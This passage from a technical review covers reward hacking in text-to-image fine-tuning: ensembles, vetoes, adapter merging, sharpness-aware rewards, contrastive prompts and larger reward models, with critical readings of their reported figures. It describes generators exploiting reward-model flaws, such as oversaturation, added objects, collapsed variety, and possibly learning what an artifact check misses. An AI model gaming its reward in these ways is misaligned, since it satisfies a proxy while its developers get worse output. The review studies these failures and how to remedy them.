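| Four adapters merged equally | 11.2% | 3.7% | 74% |
| PG-OT | 17.1% | 2.4% | |

The weighted sum did no better than HP alone at improving all four scores, and it was the easiest opponent in the human comparison. Its gap from the untuned model is small enough to be chance, but HP alone was clearly stronger. Ba and colleagues blame the weaker members. On two sets of human choices, CLIP and HPS predicted the preferred image 60% and 73% of the time, while ICT and HP managed about 88%. (ICT and one of the two test sets come from the same group.)

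PG-OT gives each prompt its own target. The base model generates 50 images for the prompt, and the method keeps those that no other image beats across all the rewards. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards those of the kept images. At intervals, GPT-4o checks the images for early signs of damage. If it finds any, the method drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Once only ICT and HP remain, the targets come from the best images in the current batch.

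Dropping rewards from the set seems to matter a lot. With per-prompt targets and all four rewards, 7.4% of images improved on every score and 7.2% got worse on every score. Adding the GPT-4o check raised the first figure to 14.9% and lowered the second to 4.3%.

The per-prompt reward targets that Ba and colleagues use probably help because they give training a point at which to stop. The paper argues that earlier methods cause hacking by using one reward ceiling for all prompts, although some prompts allow higher scores than others. But the loss it criticises subtracts the reward from a constant ceiling, which disappears when the loss is differentiated, so the ceiling's value can't cause hacking.

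### Artifacts that every reward misses

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trained Janus-Pro with rewards of quite different kinds: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. It tested each reward alone, and HPS and the detector together.

Training on any one reward worsened the scores that reward didn't measure. The detector and ORM each produced simple, object-centred scenes, and HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images. Training on the pair gave steadier, more moderate gains, but HPS still dominated and the images stayed oversaturated. Distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared with each reward alone and with the pair.

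The paper's test on 202 pairs of clean and faulty images helps explain this. HPS preferred the clean image only 53% of the time, and the detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs, so a sum of the two barely penalizes a third arm. The aesthetic predictor preferred the clean image 42% of the time, which is probably too low to be chance, so adding it to an ensemble could make this particular problem worse.

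The remedy is an extra reward, ArtifactReward, which preferred the clean image 80% of the time. It uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without changing its weights. The model answers a yes-or-no question about whether the image contains artifacts, and the reward is

p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

An automatic procedure optimises only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images. It collects the images that the model misjudges with the current question, rewrites the question based on those errors, and keeps the versions whose answers best predict the labels. The final wording mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

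The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark that GPT-4o grades. The overall score is weighted 70% for consistency with the prompt, 20% for realism and 10% for aesthetics. T2I-R1 is an earlier recipe that combines HPS, the detector, ORM and a question-answering model.

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Overall | Overall with ArtifactReward |
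| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.355 | | 0.278 | |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.359 | 0.380 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.329 | 0.382 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.370 | 0.396 |
| HPS + detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.379 | 0.401 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.392 | 0.404 |

ArtifactReward raised realism and the overall score in every row. It lowered the HPS model's aesthetic grade from 0.612 to 0.547, which the team attributes to less exaggerated colour.

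These results are more favorable to ensembles than the team's summary, which is that combining rewards helps only partially. On the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, HPS alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and the detector alone lowered it to 0.517, but the two together raised it to 0.570. The pair also scored higher than either reward alone on consistency and aesthetics. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.647 but raised the overall score only from 0.516 to 0.523.

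ArtifactReward addresses one blind spot that people had already noticed. A generator trained on it long enough could presumably learn which faults the question doesn't cover.

### Delayed hacking

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, adding HPS to GenEval training restored the backgrounds that training on GenEval alone had removed, but it only delayed and reduced the reward hacking.

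Some of the delay in hacking may simply be slower learning. The team also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval together for 300 iterations, as in the single-reward runs. The mixed run achieved 66% of the CLIP gain, 73% of the HPSv2.1 gain and 93% of the GenEval gain that training on each reward alone had produced. The same paper found that a KL penalty delays hacking but does not prevent it at equal reward. Its evidence that mixing rewards does better is a set of sample images.

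The way the team mixed the rewards may also weaken the protection. A third of the prompts came from each reward's dataset, and each prompt was labeled with its reward type. If each image was scored only by the reward on its label, no image had to score well on all three. Training on one reward could then limit exploitation of another only through the generator weights they share.

### Vetoes

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports the newest evidence, from the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2-dev. The team trained the model with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that needs only reward scores, not reward gradients. Gemini-3.5-flash compared the tuned model's images with the base model's on 1,000 real user prompts.

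Training on the team's own preference model alone, which had learned from about 5 million human votes, gave a win rate of only 51%. Adding a checklist of what the prompt asks for raised the win rate to 59%. But the checklist created a new way to exploit the reward, because extra objects make the requested ones easier to recognise. When a prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

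The team therefore added a second checklist that penalises unrequested content. It flattened some backgrounds to plain white when applied to every prompt, but raised the win rate to 64% when applied only to prompts that must be followed strictly. The team normalises each score by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, then adds the scores with equal weights, which avoids the hand-tuning that DRaFT needs.

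The two detectors mentioned earlier, for unrequested garbled text and for drift towards photorealism, came from an examination of 205 failures of this model. The team tried two ways of using them. Adding the detectors' scores to the sum gave a win rate of 53%. Using them as a veto gave 63%. If a detector finds a fault, the veto changes the normalised preference score z to

min(z, 0)

An image with garbled text gets no reward for attractiveness, but avoiding garbled text adds no bonus. The generator therefore can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detector. This is close to taking the minimum over the rewards, applied only when a known fault appears.

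The veto didn't raise the overall win rate above the 64% reached without detectors, although the model with the veto won more often on prompt fidelity and clean text. These figures come from one random seed, and the team chose each run's best checkpoint with the same judge and prompts used to measure the win rates.

### Merging adapters

Suppose two adapters trained on different rewards consist of a shared part s and private parts p₁ and p₂. Their average is

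s + p₁/2 + p₂/2

Merging preserves changes learned from both rewards and halves those learned from only one. This is useful if each flaw comes from only one reward and the improvements come from both. However, a flaw that both rewards encourage remains at full strength, and a useful skill learned from only one reward is weakened.

Clark and colleagues merged adapters trained on PickScore and HPSv2 and could vary the style smoothly by changing the two coefficients. Images from the merged adapters were more saturated and detailed than the base model's, so merging combined the two styles without removing the saturation. They did not measure reward hacking or variety in this experiment.

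Merging adapters can also cancel most of the effect of training. When *VersaT2I* (2024) combined adapters with coefficients that added up to 1, the adapters' effect almost disappeared. The formula would lead one to expect this if the adapters had little in common.

The FLUX.2 team had more success by averaging the adapter trained without detectors with the one trained with the veto, which raised the win rate to 66%. Averaging two checkpoints from the veto run gave 64%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the different rewards. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models' images, the base model scored 1,133, the model trained without detectors 1,190 and the merged model 1,202. The total gain of 69 points exceeds the margin of error of about 13, but the 12-point gain from merging does not.

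### Rewards for variety

A sum or a minimum of single-image scores is itself a single-image score, so none of these combinations rewards the generator for varying its pictures. Dropout in the reward model, which works like an ensemble of thinned copies of one network, has the same limitation and didn't prevent collapse in Clark and colleagues' runs.

They did intend their extra reward for differences within a batch to increase variety. Comparing every pair of images would have been ideal, but to save computation they paired the batch with itself in reverse order, so a batch of four gives two pairs, the first image with the last and the second with the third. They measured each pair's difference by Euclidean distance or with the LPIPS network. Neither worked well, and a large weight on LPIPS led to the overly stylised pictures described earlier.

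The design suggests why. With 45 animal prompts, two random images share a prompt in only about one of 45 pairs, so the term mostly rewarded images of different animals for looking different and rarely compared two images of the same animal. Distance between images is also easy to exploit. The largest possible Euclidean distance is between a black image and a white one, and LPIPS is a neural network whose gradient may lead to odd textures as easily as a reward model's does. The reward always rises with distance, whether or not the variety looks natural.

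A more principled version scores how closely a whole set of images matches a set with the right variety. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, use the FID to real photographs as the score. The FID normally needs about 50,000 images, which takes too much computation to repeat at every training step, and its single number doesn't show which images were good. They solve these problems in four steps.

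1. Generate a reference set of 5,000 images with the current model.
2. Replace 50 of them, chosen at random, with new images of the same classes.
3. Compute the FID of the changed set, and give its negative to all 50 new images as their reward.
4. Repeat with other groups of 50, reinforce the images from the best groups, and regenerate the reference set every 10 training steps.

A one-dimensional example shows how FID rewards variety. Suppose real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while generated images have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The FID is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Replacing 1% of the generated images with images at 0 raises it to 0.2525, while replacing the same 1% with equal numbers of images at +2 and −2 lowers it to 0.215. Unusual images therefore earn more reward than typical ones, but this advantage disappears once the generated images have the same spread as the real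 ones.

Li and colleagues tested the method with policy gradients on SiT, a generator that takes one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names instead of a written prompt. The FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77 after 450 steps. Training the same model on ImageReward until the reward stopped rising gave an FID of 34.26. A high FID alone doesn't prove collapse, but the sample images also had little variety and strange rainbow patterns.

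The generator seems not to have learned to exploit Inception, the network used to compute the FID, since the same distance computed with a different network, DINOv2, fell from 230 to 165. Precision, which measures how realistic the images are, rose from 0.698 to 0.729. Recall, a measure of variety, fell from 0.753 to 0.726, while coverage, another measure of variety, rose from 0.870 to 0.895. The method therefore improved quality and roughly preserved variety, but it needed early stopping because the FID was back up to 6.04 at step 500.

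Inception is differentiable, so a version that uses reward gradients should be possible, but Li and colleagues didn't try one. Text-to-image generation is harder because there is no fixed list of classes from which to build the reference set. Most reward fine-tuning also isn't meant to match real photographs. A developer who wants attractive and varied images of foxes would need a collection of such images to compare against, and similar collections for everything else users might request.

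## Can the reward's gradient be made harder to exploit?

Adding more rewards leaves the flaws of each reward model in place. Other researchers keep a single reward model and change the gradient that the generator follows, or they train a better reward model.

### Scoring the worst nearby image

Kim and Sim had linked sharp rewards to lower scores on outside reward models. Their remedy, RSA-FT (Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning), replaces an image's reward with the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood around it:

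r̃(x) = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ shorter than ρ

In the fox example, suppose the oil painting's 6.0 depends on an exact pattern of fine texture, so its score falls by 20 for each unit of change to the image, while the photograph's 5.4 falls by only 1. With ρ = 0.05, the flattened scores are 5.0 for the oil painting and 5.35 for the photograph, so the photograph now ranks higher. But if the reward model overrates all garish oil paintings, the oil painting's score also falls by only 1 per unit. Its flattened score is then 5.95, and it still ranks first. Flattening therefore corrects errors that disappear when the image changes slightly, but not errors that persist. A bias toward saturated colour probably persists, because no tiny change to the pixels removes a colour cast.

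One update of RSA-FT has six steps.

1. Draw a prompt and starting noise, and generate an image.
2. Compute the reward's gradient with respect to the image, g_x, and with respect to the generator's weights, g_θ.
3. Find the change that moves the image a distance ρ against its gradient, δ = −ρ g_x/‖g_x‖.
4. Find the change that moves the weights a distance ρ_w against theirs, ε = −ρ_w g_θ/‖g_θ‖.
5. Generate the image with the weights θ + ε, add δ to it, and compute the reward's gradient with respect to the weights there. Treat δ and ε as constants.
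6. Use this gradient to update the original weights θ.

The idea of changing the weights comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for training ordinary networks to reach weights where small changes barely affect the loss. The two changes probe different flaws because changing the weights yields only images that the generator can draw, while a change to the pixels can be any pattern.

For a small ρ, the flattened reward is approximately r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, the ordinary reward minus a penalty for steepness. For a linear reward the penalty is constant, so the gradient is unchanged and RSA-FT has no effect on the adversarial direction in the earlier linear example. It can help only where the reward is steeper at some images than at others.

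The best radius for both changes was 0.01. Under the formula as written, a change of this size, spread evenly over the 786,432 values of a 512-pixel image, moves each value by about three thousandths of a brightness level. It is surprising that such a small change affects training, and the released method may scale it differently from the formula.

### Results for RSA-FT

Kim and Sim used HPSv2 as the reward to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four direct-gradient methods and larger generators with ReFL and DRTune. The table shows scores on the HPSv2 test prompts before and after adding RSA-FT. HPSv2.1 scores are in units of 0.01.

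| Generator | Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Untuned | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| | DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| | AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| | ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| | DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |
| SDXL | Untuned | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
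| | ReFL | 31.21 → 32.66 | 22.66 → 23.08 | 1.039 → 1.111 |
| | DRTune | 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.78 → 22.94 | 1.095 → 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Untuned | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| | ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.37 → 22.41 | 1.151 → 1.168 |
| | DRTune | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.162 → 1.212 |

Several of the gains printed in the paper don't match its scores. For Stable Diffusion 3, it prints HPSv2.1 gains of 1.45 and 1.38, the same as for SDXL, but the scores give 0.21 and 0.55. The main results also list an ImageReward of 1.452 for DRTune with RSA-FT on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The paper's text and its ablation study both give 0.903, which is far more plausible. (The ablation study is also the source of ReFL's 0.932, which the main results print as 0.903.)

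AlignProp's gain of 7.09 is by far the largest, but RSA-FT seems to have improved a training run that was going badly. Without RSA-FT, this run had barely improved on the untuned model, whereas the DRTune team's AlignProp run had reached 34.0 on the same metric.

RSA-FT raised the training reward, HPSv2.1, in every row, so higher outside scores don't by themselves show less hacking. Without RSA-FT, going from DRaFT-LV to ReFL on Stable Diffusion 1.5 adds about 0.16 to PickScore and 0.083 to ImageReward for each point of HPSv2.1. AlignProp with RSA-FT reached an HPSv2.1 of 32.02, where those rates predict a PickScore of 21.49 and an ImageReward of 0.55. It scored 21.53 and 0.53, about what one would expect from a method without RSA-FT at the same training reward.

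The evidence on SDXL is better. ReFL with RSA-FT scores 23.08 on PickScore and 32.66 on HPSv2.1, while DRTune without RSA-FT scores 22.78 and 32.36. On Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary training lowered PickScore slightly below the untuned model's, but with RSA-FT it matched the untuned model's. The HPSv2.1 gains on Flux were small, at 0.16 for ReFL and 0.26 for DRTune.

Kim and Sim report that each change helps alone and that the two work best together. Their figures mostly support this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, though with DRTune each change alone lowered PickScore. On Stable Diffusion 3 with DRTune, changing only the weights gave 32.01 on HPSv2.1, higher than the 31.86 from both changes together. Changing only the image gave 31.50 at the best radius, but 31.20 at a radius ten times larger and 31.29 at one ten times smaller, both slightly below the 31.31 of ordinary DRTune. Kim and Sim also chose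 the radius using the test prompts on which they report results, which slightly favours RSA-FT.

Seventeen people compared images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 fine-tuned with and without RSA-FT. They preferred the RSA-FT images 57% to 65% of the time for visual quality and 57% to 68% of the time for prompt match. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study is too small for firm conclusions. It also doesn't show whether people preferred either version to the untuned generator.

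None of these results measures variety. The closest measure is the FID between each tuned model's images and the untuned model's. With RSA-FT, it fell from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL and rose from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune. The flattened reward still scores each image separately, so it does not encourage variety.

### Subtracting a contrasting prompt

HPSv2 and PickScore compute a score by multiplying an image embedding f(x) by a text embedding C. SRPO (Semantic Relative Preference Optimization), the method of Shen and colleagues, uses two text embeddings for the same image. C₁ comes from the prompt with a desired quality added, such as "realistic", and C₂ from the prompt with an unwanted one. The reward is the difference:

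r(x) = f(x)·C₁ − f(x)·C₂ = f(x)·(C₁ − C₂)

Shen and colleagues reason that most of a reward model's bias comes from the image embedding, so the bias raises both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose an embedding has three entries, for gloss, resemblance to a fox, and realism. If C₁ is (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) and C₂ is (0.5, 0.6, −0.3), their difference is (0, 0, 0.6), so gloss no longer adds to the reward.

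Resemblance to a fox no longer earns any reward either. Shen and colleagues suggest giving the two scores different weights, or using the formula f(x)·((1 − k)C₂ + kC₁). With k = 1.5, the text side becomes (0.5, 0.6, 0.6). This restores the reward for the fox and doubles the reward for realism, but also restores the whole reward for gloss. As long as the two texts match on both gloss and the fox, no choice of weights can remove the reward for gloss and keep the reward for the fox.

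The loss of prompt fidelity was small in practice, perhaps because Flux already follows prompts well and training was short. In Shen and colleagues' test, GenEval fell from 0.678 to 0.665. Chen and colleagues ran SRPO separately and found that GenEval fell more, from 0.663 to 0.623, and that CLIP similarity to the prompt fell from 0.315 to 0.302.

The aesthetic predictor has no text input to contrast, so Shen and colleagues add a little noise to a copy of the image and subtract the copy's score from the original's. They report less reward hacking, based on sample images.

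### Training early steps with known noise

SRPO also has a way of training every part of the sampling chain, called Direct-Align. It first generates an image x_0 without storing derivatives, then adds noise ε that it keeps a record of, giving x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε. Removing exactly that noise would restore x_0. Direct-Align has the network predict a small share of the noise, Δσ, and removes the rest from the record:

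x̂_0 = (x_t − Δσ ε_θ − (σ_t − Δσ) ε) / α_t

This rearranges to x_0 + (Δσ/α_t)(ε − ε_θ), the original image plus a small error from the network. The result is clear enough to score even when x_t is 95% noise. The gradient passes through only one call to the network, so training the early steps doesn't make it explode.

To find out which steps cause the damage, the team trained three Flux models on PickScore, one on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, one on all of them, and one on the least noisy quarter. For 200 prompts, annotators marked which model's image was worst for oversaturation, smoothness or missing detail. They most often marked the model trained on the least noisy quarter, which corresponds to the late steps. Training on all levels also led to considerable hacking. Direct-Align therefore gives late steps less weight. Without this reduction, the images became oversaturated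 and had unnatural textures.

The human ratings show that changing the steps wasn't enough. The table's human columns give the share of images that annotators rated "excellent".

| Model | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | HPSv2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flux, untuned | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 0.289 |
| Direct-Align with the ordinary reward | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 0.294 |
| SRPO | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 0.289 |

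Direct-Align with the ordinary HPSv2.1 reward made Flux look less realistic, and the contrasting prompts account for the whole improvement from SRPO. Although people liked SRPO's images far more, its HPSv2.1 score ended where it began, so that score alone would not have shown the improvement.

These are the largest gains in human evaluations of any remedy for a single reward model. However, the team trained for realism and asked annotators about realism, which fairly tests that goal but not the generator's general quality. The contrast also depends on the concepts the reward model has learned, and words common in its training data, such as "painting", worked best. The team's training took ten minutes on 32 GPUs, and Chen and colleagues' run lasted 20 steps, so neither run shows whether a generator would start to exploit the contrast itself with longer training.

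### Learning the direction

Chen and colleagues found that adding "realistic" to the scoring text lowered HPSv2.1's inflated score for a glossy picture, so changing the text can offset a bias in the score. Hand-picked words are a crude way to do this, so in their method, D²-Align, they look for a direction in the reward model's text-embedding space that offsets the bias.

The first stage freezes Flux and the reward model and trains only a vector b. If e is the embedding of the prompt, the method computes

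e₊ = normalised (e + b), e₋ = normalised (e − b), ẽ = e₋ + 1.5 (e₊ − e₋)

and scores the image against ẽ instead of e. Over 3,000 steps, training adjusts b to make this guided score as high as possible on Flux's own images. The second stage freezes b and trains Flux on the guided score for 20 steps, using the same known-noise reconstruction as Direct-Align.

It isn't obvious why the vector b should correct anything. Adding "realistic" helped because it lowered the score of a bad picture. The first stage only raises scores, without human ratings or examples of bad pictures. A vector that makes everything score higher could just as well strengthen a bias.

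For a small b, ẽ is close to e + 2b, so the guided score is roughly the ordinary score plus 2f(x)·b. In a two-dimensional example with prompt embedding (1, 0) and image embedding (0.3, 0.95), the ordinary score is 0.3. With b = (0, 0.2), ẽ is (0.98, 0.39) and the score rises to 0.67, because b points towards the part of the image embedding that the prompt embedding lacks. Training on many images should turn b towards what Flux's images have in common.

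If so, the second stage gives a bonus to pictures that resemble Flux's usual output, at least as the reward model represents it. That would work like a mild penalty for moving away from the base model, which could explain why the pictures keep their normal colours and styles. It explains less well why they would be more varied than Flux's. This is only an inference from the formula, and Chen and colleagues base their argument on the results.

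They also tested the same vector with DanceGRPO, the policy-gradient method that had collapsed badly on HPSv2.1, and left the rest of DanceGRPO unchanged. The last four columns of the table are the DivGenBench scores.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Identity (lower is more varied) | Style | Layout | Tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flux, untuned | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
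| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO with the vector | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

D²-Align beat untuned Flux on all four measures of variety. It also raised the HPSv2.1 score, PickScore (from 0.240 to 0.246) and ImageReward (from 1.670 to 1.771). But its GenEval score fell, so some of the gain in layout variety may come from wrong object counts, which can raise the layout score.

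The DanceGRPO experiment is the best evidence that the vector matters, because nothing else changed. But DanceGRPO with the vector kept only 18% of its HPSv2.1 gain, and stopping DanceGRPO early would also have preserved some variety. Early stopping would probably leave the model's variety somewhere between that of Flux and the collapsed version, though, and the version with the vector was more varied than Flux in style, layout and tone. Comparing it with DanceGRPO stopped at an HPSv2.1 score of 0.319 would show how much the vector adds.

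Twenty evaluators compared five models' images for 100 prompts. They preferred D²-Align 48.2% of the time overall and 61.7% of the time for detail, where SRPO came second with 16.5%. In a separate study of variety, they chose D²-Align 35.2% of the time for identity, 37.3% for style and 33.7% for tone, when an even split would have given each model 20%. The learned vector also beat hand-picked words such as "realistic" on every measure tested.

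### Better data and larger networks

A reward model with fewer flaws would need less correction. *HPSv3* replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and adds images from newer generators and high-quality photographs to the training data. Between 9 and 19 people judged most image pairs, and their average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for the HPSv2 data. The model predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score, so it can represent uncertainty about pairs on which people disagree.

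On its own test set, HPSv3 picks the image that people preferred 76.9% of the time, against 65.3% for HPSv2. The larger network and the new data both contributed to the gain. CLIP trained under the same conditions reached only 63.5%, and the Qwen2-VL network trained on the HPSv2 data reached 66.6%. The spread added 0.6 points.

While preparing the data, the team found that an older open-source aesthetic predictor, also by Schuhmann, strongly favoured oil paintings, so they retrained it on 20,000 images before using it to select photographs.

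Higher accuracy has not made HPSv3 safe to train on, as the oversaturated pictures from Ma and colleagues' reward-gradient run on Flux showed.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, identify a different flaw in CLIP's similarity score, which penalises detail that the prompt doesn't mention. They approximate the score as the information shared by image and text, divided by the square root of the product of the information in each. If a prompt and an image contain the same 4 units of information, the score is 4/√(4 × 4) = 1. If the image also contains 12 units of background and texture, the score falls to 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.5. The formula is a rough model of CLIP, but it is consistent with the flat, simple images that some rewards produce.

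The team's ICT model does not penalize extra detail, and their HP model ignores the prompt and scores only the picture. For training data, they took pairs of images that people had ranked and added to each pair a third image, generated from a more detailed prompt written by a language model. They labelled the third image the best by default.

This default accounts for the main reported gain in accuracy. The new models, ICT and HP, ranked the third image, which was made from a detailed prompt, above the others 100% of the time. On the pairs that people had ranked, they predicted people's choices only about 65% of the time, compared with 74.8% for PickScore.

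Ba and colleagues tested their reward models with direct gradients, using DRaFT to train an adapter on Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. Training on plain CLIP similarity lowered GenEval from 0.69 to 0.13. PickScore distorted the colours and lowered GenEval to 0.66, while ICT raised it to 0.71. In a study with ten annotators and 300 prompts, the HP-trained model beat the untuned one 70.9% of the time and the PickScore-trained one 61.7% of the time. So a reward model can be better to train on even if it predicts human choices less accurately.

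Like the LAION predictor, HP ignores the prompt, and the study doesn't measure variety. HP also damaged images in the group's later tests.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested in *RewardDance* whether larger reward models are harder to hack. They trained vision-language models with 1 to 26 billion parameters to compare a generated image with a reference image for the same prompt. The reward is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the generated image is better. They then trained generators on this reward with ReFL.

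Larger reward models helped both Flux and Seedream 3.0, a generator from ByteDance, follow prompts better. Human evaluators scored how well the images matched their prompts. Flux's score rose from 67.0 to 70.7 with the smallest reward model and to 73.6 with the largest. Seedream's rose from 74.1 to 74.9 with the smallest and to 84.8 with the largest.

The evidence on hacking is weaker. Wu and colleagues track the variance of the reward over 1,000 training iterations and treat a drop as a sign of mode collapse. The variance almost vanished with the 1- and 2-billion-parameter reward models but stayed high with the largest one. However, the reward is a probability, so if every generated image easily beats its reference, all the rewards are near 1 and the variance disappears, however different the images are. Small reward models may simply give high rewards more easily. Measuring the images directly,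 for example with the Vendi Score on twenty images per prompt, would show whether the generator had lost variety.
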